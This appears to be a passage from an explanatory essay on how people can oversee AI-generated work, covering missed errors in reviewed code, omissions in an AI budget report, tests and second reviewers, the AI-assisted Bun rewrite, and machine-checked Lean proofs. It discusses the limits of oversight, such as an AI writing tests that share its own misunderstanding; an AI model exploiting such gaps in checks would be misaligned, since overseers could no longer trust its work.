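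In Oertel and colleagues' study, people took nearly 25 minutes to write a program alone and about four minutes to search an unfamiliar one for errors. By this rough comparison, checking was six times as fast, but people missed a third of the errors even though they knew there were errors to find. Someone who approves good code all day has less reason to expect an error and would probably miss more, if Bainbridge's argument about watching for rare events applies here.

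Omissions are particularly hard to catch. Ruth can check every figure in the budget report against the city's accounts, find them all correct, and still not notice that paratransit is missing. To notice, she has to think about which costs free buses would cause, and that is a large part of the work of writing the report. She could spend a few minutes listing the costs herself before reading the AI's list, then compare the two.

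### Tests and second reviewers

Tests can check far more code than a person can read. When Jarred Sumner used Claude to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, he already had a large set of tests. Willison (2026) explains that these were in a different language from Bun itself, so they could check whether the new version behaved like the old one without anyone having to understand every new line.

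A rewrite suits this method unusually well because the old program defines the right answer. Someone building a new program has to decide what it should do, and can test only the cases they think of. If an AI writes both the program and the tests, it can put the same misunderstanding into both. A test that checks whether the costs in Ruth's report add up to the total would pass, because the total also leaves out the missing cost.

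A second reviewer can also help if the two reviewers make different mistakes. If Ruth misses 20 percent of errors and her colleague independently misses 20 percent, only 4 percent get past both of them. If they always miss the same errors, the colleague doesn't catch any that Ruth missed. The AI Act applies this idea to systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other features. In most cases, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

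AI reviewers can keep up with AI writers. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that parallel agents rewrote 535,496 lines of Bun in about two days, and that every batch of changes went through two reviews meant to find faults. When the agents finished, none of the code compiled, so the computer couldn't yet turn it into a working program. Claude then spent about 12 hours fixing some 1,600 errors. The agents had put off compiling to save time, so the errors didn't mean the project had failed. But they show how much a different kind of check can find after two careful reviews.

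An AI may also be biased toward its own work. If Ruth asks the AI to compare its report with a transit planner's, it might favor its own and again miss whatever it missed when writing. The planner is a better second reviewer for the paratransit problem because she knows about it from her own work.

### Proofs that a computer checks

Mathematics offers the best case for doing without human understanding. Take VP ≠ VNP, a famous conjecture from the late 1970s. It concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a grid of other numbers. For a two-by-two grid with *a* and *b* in the top row and *c* and *d* in the bottom row, the permanent is

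$$ad + bc.$$

The formula grows very quickly for larger grids. The claim is that no method using only additions and multiplications can keep the number of steps below some fixed power of the grid's size as the grid grows.

An AI might write a long mathematical proof that few people can follow. Lean, a program that checks proofs, lets people trust it anyway. Someone writes the theorem and every step of the proof in a precise language, and Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The proof's length and tone don't affect the result. A mathematician who can't follow the proof can still be sure that the theorem, as written in Lean, is true.

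She does have to check that the file contains the right theorem. Suppose the Lean definition of the allowed methods permitted additions but not multiplications. Additions alone can't produce *ad + bc*, so the theorem would be easy to prove, and Lean would accept the proof. The result would be correct but would have almost nothing to do with VP ≠ VNP. Lean can't detect this mistake because it only checks that the proof establishes the theorem as written, not that the theorem is the one people care about.

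Checking the statement is still a much smaller job than checking the proof. The definitions may fill a few pages, many experts know what they should be, and others can reuse them once somebody has got them right. With a machine-checked proof, people therefore have to understand only a small part, which they can read carefully. This improves oversight, and for a famous theorem it solves most of the problem.

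Mathematicians read proofs to confirm that a theorem is true, but also to learn why it is true and to reuse the methods elsewhere. Someone who knows only that Lean has verified a proof can rely on the theorem but may not understand why it is true or be able to reuse the methods.

Similar methods can prove that a program meets a precise specification, such as that payroll software never pays an employee twice for the same month. But the specification has to cover everything that matters, and software that meets this one could still pay everyone too little. Budget reports are even harder to check. Nobody can write "free buses are worth the money" as a statement for Lean to check, because it depends on predictions about riders and on how much the city cares about poorer riders.

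### From students to experts

Many of the experiments on AI and understanding tested students or online volunteers for less than an hour, whereas someone who oversees AI professionally may have twenty years of experience and work with the same system for years. Some inferences from these experiments to professional oversight have support, but others are guesses.

| Inference | Status |
|---|---|
| People find fewer errors in code they made with AI than in code they wrote | Supported for short programs, including by some professional developers |
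| People who were partly involved find more errors than people who weren't involved | Supported for short programs |
| Experts follow wrong AI advice | Supported by several studies of doctors |
| Experts lose unaided skill by using AI | Conflicting results from colonoscopy |
| Teams come to understand their software less well | Plausible, but nobody has measured it |
| People check work less if they misremember the AI's ideas as their own | Conjecture |
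| Experts who use AI for years can no longer oversee it | Conjecture |

Experts may do better than students because they already know the subject. In Oertel and colleagues' experiment, each additional point that people gave their own programming ability, on a five-point scale, went with 37 percent less time per error. That is a larger difference than the 22 percent between AI-assisted and self-written code, so a good programmer checking AI code might well outperform a weak one checking her own. (Additional years of professional experience went with slightly slower searching, which is hard to explain and may be due to the small sample.)

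Today's experts learned their jobs before they had AI. A senior engineer at Anthropic said they had learned to recognize a good answer by doing the work the hard way, and would worry more about their skills if they were earlier in their career. Testing how well these experts oversee AI now can't show how well their successors will do after learning the job with AI from the first day, which is the situation Bainbridge warned about.

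Losses may also take longer to appear than any of these experiments lasted. Kewenig and colleagues describe research in one high-stakes workplace where AI brought early improvements while the experts' judgment was declining, and the loss of skill became apparent only later. An employer that measured only output would have seen the improvements first. To detect the loss in time, it would have to test people regularly on real AI mistakes, both with and without the AI.
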